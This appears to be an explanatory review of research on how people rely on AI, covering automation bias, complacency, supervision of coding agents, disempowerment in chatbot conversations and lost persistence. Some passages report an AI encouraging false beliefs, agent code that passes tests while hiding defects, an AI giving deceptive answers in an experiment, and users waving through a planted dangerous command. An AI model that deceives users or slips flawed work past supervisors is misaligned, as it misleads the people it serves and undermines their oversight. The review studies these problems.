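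Wrong output can also affect how people interpret evidence in front of them. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI system sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive to it. In the first, the treatment worked equally well for both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but doctors did not notice that it was useless. The doctors seem to have interpreted the evidence in light of the AI's labels.

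A wrong suggestion from a colleague might be just as misleading as one from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with all five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a human colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

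When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and by 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference, though this estimate is imprecise (interval −0.63 to 0.41). An analysis of both scenarios together supports the finding that the label's effect differed between them.

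Teachers corrected about half of the three-point shortfall whether the grade had supposedly come from an AI or a person, so most of the problem was not specific to AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of a competent AI grader. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios and gave these ratings only after grading. The label had a clear effect only among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

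People's attitudes to AI may matter more than whether advice is labelled as coming from AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell 40 real faces from 40 synthetic ones, with guidance that was right half the time, no better than chance. Participants who thought the guidance came from AI did worse the more positive they felt about AI, while trust in other people made no difference among those who thought it came from humans.

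### When people give AI too little weight

In other experiments, people would have done better to follow the AI more. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely were true, and anyone who answered "true" to all of those would be right about 90% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than they would have been by following it, so they must have overruled it too often.

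Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' judgements with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining pieces of evidence. They found that people gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave far too much to their own information, so distrust of AI was not the main reason their judgements departed from the rule.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI rates a statement 90% likely to be true, which is odds of 9 to 1. The person has a hunch that it is false, and such hunches are right two times out of three, or 2 to 1. If the hunch is independent of the AI's evidence, the combined odds are

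(9 / 1) × (1 / 2) = 4.5, or about 82% in favour of "true".

So the person should side with the AI. Someone who thinks their hunches are right ten times out of eleven would calculate

(9 / 1) × (1 / 10) = 0.9, or about 47% in favour of "true",

and would answer "false" while accepting everything the AI reported.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers contrasted this overconfidence with "AI neglect", which means treating the AI as less accurate than it is. Earlier research on medical diagnosis had found that neglect was the main cause, so the balance between the two probably varies by task.

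Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. Accounts of automation bias predict this drop in searching, but it only slightly reduced the quality of participants' own information. People can search less and still give the AI too little weight. Someone might glance at a statement, form a quick opinion and then overrate that opinion.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians who had the model may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked poor questions and never received it. Later results are more favourable.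 According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another trial found a modest improvement, and recent work suggests that the benefit is larger for doctors trained in AI.

People may also choose which advice to follow according to what they already believe. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. People showed no sign of general automation bias, since they overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. This tendency was no stronger for an algorithm's advice than for a human expert's.

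The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. Another possibility is that the effect is not robust. If the effect is real, asking an official to review an algorithm's decisions offers little protection to the people who need it most, because the official would correct errors that seem surprising but let through those that confirm a prejudice.

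### How overreliance and underreliance can both be real

Underreliance and overreliance occur on different cases, so the same person can make both errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. People with a correct chatbot available still got 29% wrong, so underreliance, the share of preventable mistakes that remained, was about 54%. With a wrong chatbot available, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 32%, so overreliance, the proportion of correct answers lost, was about 31%. These rough estimates assume that the groups were equally able and that nobody was misled by good advice or helped by bad.

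Most of that underreliance came from people who never opened the chat, while most who did open it accepted what they found. A person can be too reluctant to ask an assistant and still be too willing to believe its answer. People who already direct an assistant many times a day have mostly overcome the reluctance to ask, so overreliance may be the larger risk for them. Whether they also become more deferential over months of use is a separate question.

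People may also be more likely to follow wrong advice when they have no firm opinion of their own. Few people have one about the turtle in "Momo", so they don't resist the AI's answer, whereas the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment formed their own opinions and kept them. The form of the advice may also contribute. The fact-checkers saw a probability, which encourages people to compare it with their own view, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer in confident prose. Jovchevski and colleagues note that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's own analysis.

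*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It describes overreliance and underreliance as opposite forms of badly adjusted trust and connects both to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A person with this bias follows an AI too readily when it agrees with them and too reluctantly when it doesn't. The review also reports that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to check, which suggests that overreliance should be worst on the tasks for which people most want help.

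The experiments are also unrepresentative of everyday use. Researchers who study overreliance make the AI wrong far more often than current models usually are, because otherwise they would have few errors to observe. Researchers who study underreliance tend to pick tasks at which the AI beats people. The results show that both overreliance and underreliance occur and what makes them more likely, but not which is more common in ordinary life. As models improve, people will have fewer occasions to over-rely on them, and each rejection of good advice will become harder to justify. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, keeping humans involved would barely improve on letting the AI decide every case.

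### What is wrong with automation bias

It is not obvious what is wrong with following a machine if doing so usually gives better results. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that it depends on what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine without looking at evidence that was readily available. The researchers regard this as a kind of negligence, like a doctor signing a report without looking at the scan. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

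Their example of the strong form comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators acted because the system had classified the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in such cases the operator defers to the machine as a higher authority. They object that this interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. The objection concerns how the person reached the decision, so it would apply even if the machine were right.

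A critic could reply that accuracy matters more than who does the judging. A patient would presumably prefer a doctor who defers to a better diagnostician over one who judges independently and gets it wrong. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people who went against a confident AI made more mistakes. But organisations usually put a person in charge of a machine to catch its failures, and someone who sides with it regardless of the evidence cannot do that job. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people can tell the machine's errors from their own. Shaw and Nave's participants could do so to some extent once they had money at stake and immediate feedback.

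Jovchevski and colleagues also define automation bias more narrowly than people do in everyday usage, counting an error only if the person had access to evidence against the machine. The students with accurate gauges and the Greek teachers with every answer marked had such evidence, but someone who had never seen "Momo" and accepted a wrong colour for the turtle did not, unless they could have looked it up. The definition also excludes an analyst whose employer allows only a few seconds to approve each recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues treat such cases as misuse of the system.

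## Whether deference grows with repeated use and reduces autonomy

People who use an assistant repeatedly see many results, most of them good. Single-session advice experiments cannot show how this experience affects checking, because they end before participants have gained it. Older research on automation suggests that when a system is nearly always right, people check it less because checks seldom find errors, and so they miss the rare failure. Psychologists call this complacency, a term that implies checking less is a mistake, though it is sometimes sensible.

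### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if

cost of the check < error rate × chance that the check catches the error × cost of an uncaught error

Suppose an office manager has an AI assistant summarise meetings. Checking a summary against her notes takes 3 minutes and catches any mistake, while a mistake she misses takes 60 minutes to sort out later. If one summary in ten contains a mistake, each 3-minute check saves her an average of 6 minutes later. If one in fifty does, each check saves only 1.2 minutes, so she would do better to stop checking. Checking saves time overall only if more than 5% of summaries contain a mistake (3/60).

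The assistant also drafts contracts. Checking one takes 30 minutes, but an uncaught mistake wastes 50 hours, so the break-even rate is only 1%. If one draft in fifty contains a mistake, she should stop checking summaries but keep checking every contract. If her checks caught only half the mistakes, both break-even rates would double, because the same checking time would bring half the benefit.

In practice she doesn't know the error rate. After n correct results in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A hundred correct results are compatible with an error rate of 3%, which is good enough for summaries but not for contracts, which would need a run of about 300. A result counts towards the run only if she would have noticed a mistake in it, so she learns nothing from summaries she filed unread. Once she stops checking, she may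 not notice if a new version of the model makes more mistakes. Checking one summary in ten at random would take an average of 18 seconds per summary and give her some warning.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching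 its failures than people with the variable one.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they were able to monitor it, but attended to it less when they had other work to do. Someone who answers email while an AI agent works is in a similar position.

Some of the people with constant reliability used a routine that was consistently poor, so checking it would have been worthwhile. Predictability may therefore matter as well as reliability, if people stop checking once a system's performance stops changing.

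*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* challenges this interpretation. It compares how real operators divide attention between tasks with how an ideal operator would. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit growing complacency. However, the model uses the same ideal at every level of reliability, while the office manager's best policy depends on how often the assistant is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

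### Experienced users of AI agents

Much of the field evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic says people use for an average of 20 hours a week. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approve and could interrupt the agent at any point.

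| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. In its view, newer users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

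This is plausible, but settling the question would require knowing how many errors each group let through, which the study did not measure. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can test it before releasing it.

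The most experienced users were also an unusual group. Anthropic's auto-approve figures, published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who tried the tool ten times and gave up appear only in the figures for less experienced users.

Experienced users of the ordinary Claude chat seem to delegate less passively. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier went back and forth with Claude more than newer users did, and were much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. They may have learned to work this way, or early adopters may always have done so. Some may also have moved their hands-off work to agents and kept the chat for more collaborative tasks.

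A later experiment casts doubt on how carefully people checked actions when approving them step by step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. That difference alone could be sensible, since most single commands are harmless and a bad plan wastes a lot of work. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

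The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Since 14 August 2026, this check has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Users who give up step-by-step approval for it probably lose little protection. However, newcomers no longer start by approving each step, and nobody yet knows whether they will learn when to interrupt without that experience.

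### Whether supervisors notice mistakes

Letting an agent run and stepping in when needed works only if people can tell when they are needed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 79% of those failures they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

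In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory test, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own work, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts somewhat against the view that people learn to supervise agents by using them.

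A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who had not, so this is a hint at most. It matches what one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

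Experienced developers also take shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

### Changes over weeks and months

Few studies follow the same people for long, and their results are mixed. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news stories with a fact-checking chatbot over four weeks. Fourteen of them (21%) shifted from describing their own efforts to describing how the chatbot did the checking for them.

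*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times. Daily AI use rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. The fall could reflect weaker ability, harder problems or a more realistic view of how difficult verification is.

The participants in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* had earlier taken part in a five-week experiment. Some used an AI system for at least ten minutes a day, and others carried on as normal. Neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence, though five weeks may be too short for one to develop.

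People may also stop looking at the original material. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos over three rounds, and by the end 15% to 17% more of them were asking the AI without watching the relevant part. After the AI began giving deceptive answers in the second round, the share who checked its answer against a short video rose from 7.9% to 15.7%, so some people became more careful, though most still did not check.

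### Two meanings of autonomy

Whether growing reliance reduces a person's autonomy depends on what autonomy means. In one sense, people are autonomous if they can weigh the evidence and reach a decision on their own. In another, they are autonomous if they act on values they would endorse on reflection, even if someone else weighs the evidence and decides for them.

Sharma and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?*, focus mainly on the second sense. They define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They argue that neither deference nor the loss of a skill is necessarily disempowering. A sailor who switches to GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants, so she has lost some autonomy, but only in the first sense.

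The opposite can also happen. In another of their examples, someone who values a forest is asked to comment on a plan to clear it and, short of time, has an AI write the comment. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values, though they are still able to judge the plan.

Giving the orders does not protect either kind of autonomy. Shao and colleagues classed 72% of Claude conversations as led by the human, but someone can lead a conversation and still let the AI decide what they want or believe. For example, a nurse might ask an assistant whether to take a job at another hospital. The assistant compares the two jobs on salary, promotion prospects and commuting time. She asks it to score them, and the new one scores higher. It then offers to draft a resignation letter, and she tells it to go ahead.

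She gave every instruction, but the AI chose the criteria, supplied the facts and proposed the next step. Her friends on the ward never came up. If, on reflection, she would have put them first, she has followed a ranking that isn't hers. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself amount to control over the resulting action. Philosophers have long described a similar predicament, that of a master who gives all the orders and comes to depend on the servant.

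### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Category | How it arises | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
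|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI encourages false beliefs | It confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that express their values | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

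Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

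"Potential" means a risk, because the researchers could not observe users' values or what they did afterwards. They counted disempowerment as having happened only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Some users, for example, sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Most people with regrets probably don't return to say so, so the true rates are likely higher. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale.

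In these conversations, users usually invited the AI to take over, and their orders were requests to be told what to do. They asked "what should I do" and "am I wrong", and often accepted a finished script with a word like "perfect". While searching for users who treated the AI as an authority, Sharma and colleagues also found some who did the reverse and made it call them "Master". They suggest that this could inflate a person's sense of their own authority, but they have no evidence on whether it does.

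The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or taken on moral judgements that weren't theirs, and many of these users expressed regret. People seem to rate such conversations poorly only once they notice a problem, and someone who has adopted a false belief has no reason to notice one.

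In the same data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the highest-risk topics. This does not show that individuals become more deferential with repeated use. Different people may have given feedback each month, and the researchers did not track anyone across conversations.

### Freed time and the illusion of control

Defenders of delegation can reply that it often increases autonomy in the second sense. A parent who hands over the household accounts has more time for the children, and may care far more about them than about the accounts. Regular users told Dissanayake and colleagues that AI saved them time and effort and let them turn their attention elsewhere. One scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

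This reply works well for tasks where people care about the result but not who produced it, such as converting a file or fixing a formula. It works less well for a message ending a relationship, because the sender also cares about deciding what to say.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, they argue that users have less control than they think, even over what they choose to delegate. Users seem to be in charge because they can type anything and regenerate any answer. But a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine lists many sources, and the user cannot see which views it left out. Trying another chatbot may not help much. In research the paper cites, models from several families all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. Chatbots also tend to offer a choice of next steps, which feels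 like control but distracts users from disputing the last answer.

Search engines also make hidden choices when they rank results, and a chatbot user can ask in one sentence for three opposing views. In the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, most users who challenged Claude's reasoning had a productive exchange. Ghosh and colleagues are right, though, that the user has to think of objecting, and someone who has already received a hundred good answers may be less likely to do so.

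Users seem at least partly aware that their control is limited. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users reported more satisfaction than sense of control (d = 0.72), and that their trust in the chatbot and their checking habits explained little of the gap. It suggests that users lack a way to make corrections with a predictable and lasting effect. For instance, a user who tells a chatbot to stop guessing at figures may have to repeat the instruction the next day.

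## Whether instant answers make people give up sooner

People with an AI assistant need less persistence on difficult tasks, because they can hand a problem over as soon as it becomes tedious. They might then give up sooner when they have to work alone, for example in an exam or during an outage. The main evidence that this happens comes from three experiments by Liu and colleagues, which appeared in April 2026.

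### Fractions and reading, with and without AI

Participants did calculations with fractions in the first two experiments and answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in the third. All three experiments used the design described earlier, in which one group loses its AI assistant partway through, a control group never has one, and both do the last three problems without AI. The assistant ran GPT-5 in a sidebar and could already see the problem, so participants hardly had to type anything. It disappeared after 12, 11 or five problems, depending on the experiment. The AI group was told at the start that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

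Participants could skip any problem by clicking a button. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so skipping cost them nothing.

| Experiment | People recruited | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

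The first experiment found the largest drop in correct answers, but its result is also the easiest to doubt. It didn't test participants' ability before the assistant appeared, so the rule for excluding people who couldn't do the problems relied on ones that the AI group solved with help. Someone who couldn't add fractions might pass with the AI and stay in the analysis, while an equally weak person in the control group would fail and be excluded. The AI group would then contain more weak participants and do worse on the last three problems, even if using the AI had no effect on anyone.

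Experiment 2 fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The control group also got a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The gap in skipping shrank from nine points to three, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group still solved fewer of the final ones (78% against 85%), but the difference in skipping could again be due to chance.

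The reading experiment found a clear difference in skipping (d = 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.72), but few problems were skipped. The AI group had 85 people with three problems each, so its 8% skip rate is about 20 skipped problems, compared with two or three in the control group. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell to 6%. The difference remained statistically significant, but it depends on the behaviour of somewhere between five and 20 people.

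Another problem is that the two groups got different instructions. In experiments 2 and 3, the researchers "highly" encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to take their time, which comes close to telling people to persist. In experiment 2, they also recommended pen and paper to the control group only. Experiment 1 did not have this flaw, but it had the exclusion problem, so each experiment has at least one of the two problems.

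### How much of the drop is giving up

Liu and colleagues counted skipped fraction problems as wrong, so skipping accounts for some of the fall in correct answers. In experiment 1, the AI group's skip rate was nine percentage points higher and its solve rate was 17 points lower. Even if participants would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap. The proportions are similar in the other two experiments.

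The rest of the gap comes from problems that people attempted but got wrong. The AI group solved about 71% of the problems they attempted in experiment 1, compared with 83% for the control group. The figures were 79% and 83% in experiment 2, and 83% and 90% in experiment 3. Some of the wrong answers may also reflect giving up, since a bored participant can type a guess. For this reason, answers given in under five seconds counted as skips in the reading experiment. The time people worked on a problem before abandoning it would measure persistence more directly than either figure.

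### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

In experiment 2, 61% of the AI group mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved fewer of the final problems than any other group, while people who mainly asked for hints did about as well as the control group. From the easy problems at the start to the final ones, the skip rate rose by 11 percentage points among people who asked for answers, 6 in the control group and 4 among people who asked for hints. For every seven participants, the people who asked for answers skipped about one more problem than the control group. The confidence interval for that difference just reaches zero (d = 0.18, interval 0.00 to 0.37).

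Participants chose what to ask for, so the AI may not be the cause. People who were tired, uninterested or unsure of themselves were probably more likely to ask for answers and to skip a problem later, regardless of how they had used the AI. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that, among students learning to write proofs, those with less confidence in their own ability used AI more.

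The comparison with each person's earlier score only partly deals with this. The easy problems took one step, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three final problems took several. Someone who could manage one step but not several would ask for answers in the middle of the session and skip problems at the end. They would seem to have got worse during the session, even though only the problems had changed.

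Other studies have found similar patterns and have the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI after learning with or without an assistant. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was among people who had asked for explanations, and people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied a board game in which players who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

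A randomised comparison in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) is more informative. Among people learning with an AI, those who received feedback intended to make them reflect on their own thinking asked the AI for fewer solutions than the others did, and later scored higher without it. This makes it more likely that asking for answers does some harm, although the feedback could also have made people think harder in general. The experiment measured correct answers, so it cannot show whether people persisted for longer.

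### Whether instant answers reset expectations

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. After an assistant has solved eleven fraction problems in seconds, spending two minutes on the next one may feel excessive, though it would have felt normal before. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to good things until they seem ordinary. This would reinforce itself, because people who find unaided work more tiresome delegate more of it. Liu and colleagues also propose that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

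People who asked for hints did not skip more than the control group, even though hints arrive as fast as answers. This suggests that fast replies alone are not enough to make people give up. Instant answers might still have that effect if what matters is how soon the whole task is finished, since a hint leaves most of the work to the user.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI users misjudge how long things take. The study used 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average to within about three seconds, but predictions for working with GPT-4o were almost a minute too short. Frequent AI users misjudged by about as much as everyone else.

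So people do expect AI to be very fast, but they haven't forgotten how long unaided work takes. This counts against the simple idea that regular users come to think everything takes seconds. They may still know that a job will take four minutes but resent it more than they used to. Participants who had AI also rated the tasks as less effortful, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, even though on average they finished no sooner. If AI use changes expectations at all, it could change how much effort people think is reasonable.

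### Other explanations for the drop

The control group had more practice. By the end of the session, they had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves, while many people in the AI group had watched an assistant solve them. The first of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of an earlier one. The second used 2/3 + 1/4 again, so a control participant might have remembered that it makes 11/12. People who don't remember how to do a problem are more likely both to skip it and to get it wrong.

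People can improve a lot at a task within a session. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who did logic puzzles without asking for AI help got much faster, eventually solving 3.86 items a minute. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 a minute after the AI was removed, though they may have been slower to begin with. Practice is a weaker explanation for the reading experiment, because people don't become much better readers over five short passages and no passage was repeated. Yet the gap there was twice as large as in experiment 2.

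Annoyance at losing a useful tool could also make people skip problems. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) warn that a fall in performance after someone loses a tool does not show that using it damaged their abilities. A carpenter works more slowly without a power saw, even if using the saw did their skills no harm. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, neither group had AI for the final problems, so its absence alone cannot explain the gap between them. But the AI group had just lost it, and losing something that does all the work is more irritating than losing a panel of tips.

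flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a post on a personal blog, objects along these lines that the experiments demonstrate withdrawal, the reaction of people who have got used to a reward and suddenly stop receiving it. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) makes a milder version of the point about experiments that take AI away and test people at once: the drop may reflect motivation, or adjustment to new conditions.

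There is some direct evidence of lower motivation. Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments with about 3,500 participants, some of whom used ChatGPT for a first task, such as drafting an email, and then did a second task without it. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. This may have little to do with AI. *Creating a model of cross-task motivation*, a review, describes research by Shin and Grant in which a very interesting first task made the next one seem duller. Irritation and this contrast effect would probably both fade within hours, but a changed idea of how much effort is reasonable might last longer. Testing people again the next day would help to distinguish a lasting change from the temporary effects.

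Finally, participants had little reason to try. In *Effects of experimental situation on group cooperation and individual performance*, online workers on fixed pay did worse on a dull task than those with an incentive, but university students did not show this difference. Low stakes alone cannot explain a difference between two groups with the same pay, but they may let a slight drop in enthusiasm turn into skipping, which is not an option for someone who has to finish their tax return after a morning of using ChatGPT.

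An experiment that paid people according to how well they did found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an AI assistant. Participants could earn up to about $18, when the local minimum wage was little more than a dollar an hour. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without AI. The AI group did no worse than the others, and its less educated members did slightly better (0.17 standard deviations). But the questions were about the same business problem, so people could draw on the analysis the AI had just given them. In the other experiments, the final problems were mostly new. Nobody has yet tested whether paying people for correct answers would stop them skipping problems.

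No other team appears to have repeated these experiments and measured skipping. The nearest attempt is *Designing Against Deskilling*, in which people who had learned with AI, without the extra feedback, later got 62% of questions right on their own, compared with 65% for people who had learned without AI. This difference (d of about 0.09) could be due to chance but is also compatible with a small real effect. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly about learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used almost three years of data from a commercial maths platform and linked generative AI to less study time and less knowledge gained. Students who spend less time on a problem may be giving up on it or may have had an AI finish it for them, and a lasting loss of ability would be a separate effect from either.

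### Patience

Patience is willingness to wait, or to tolerate slowness in other people, and it doesn't always go with persistence. A student who skips every hard fraction problem may still wait calmly in a queue for an hour, and a determined programmer may lose patience in a slow meeting. The skip rates measure persistence, so they don't show whether AI makes people impatient.

Psychologists often measure impatience by delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value as it moves into the future. The usual formula is

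V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what a reward of A dollars is worth now if it arrives in D days. A higher k means more impatience. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives the example of someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week. By this formula their k is at least 0.25. Someone who takes $54 today over $55 in 117 days may have a k as low as 0.00016. A person's k is fairly stable over a year, so a lasting rise among people who had started using AI would be good evidence that it makes them impatient. No published study seems to have looked for one.

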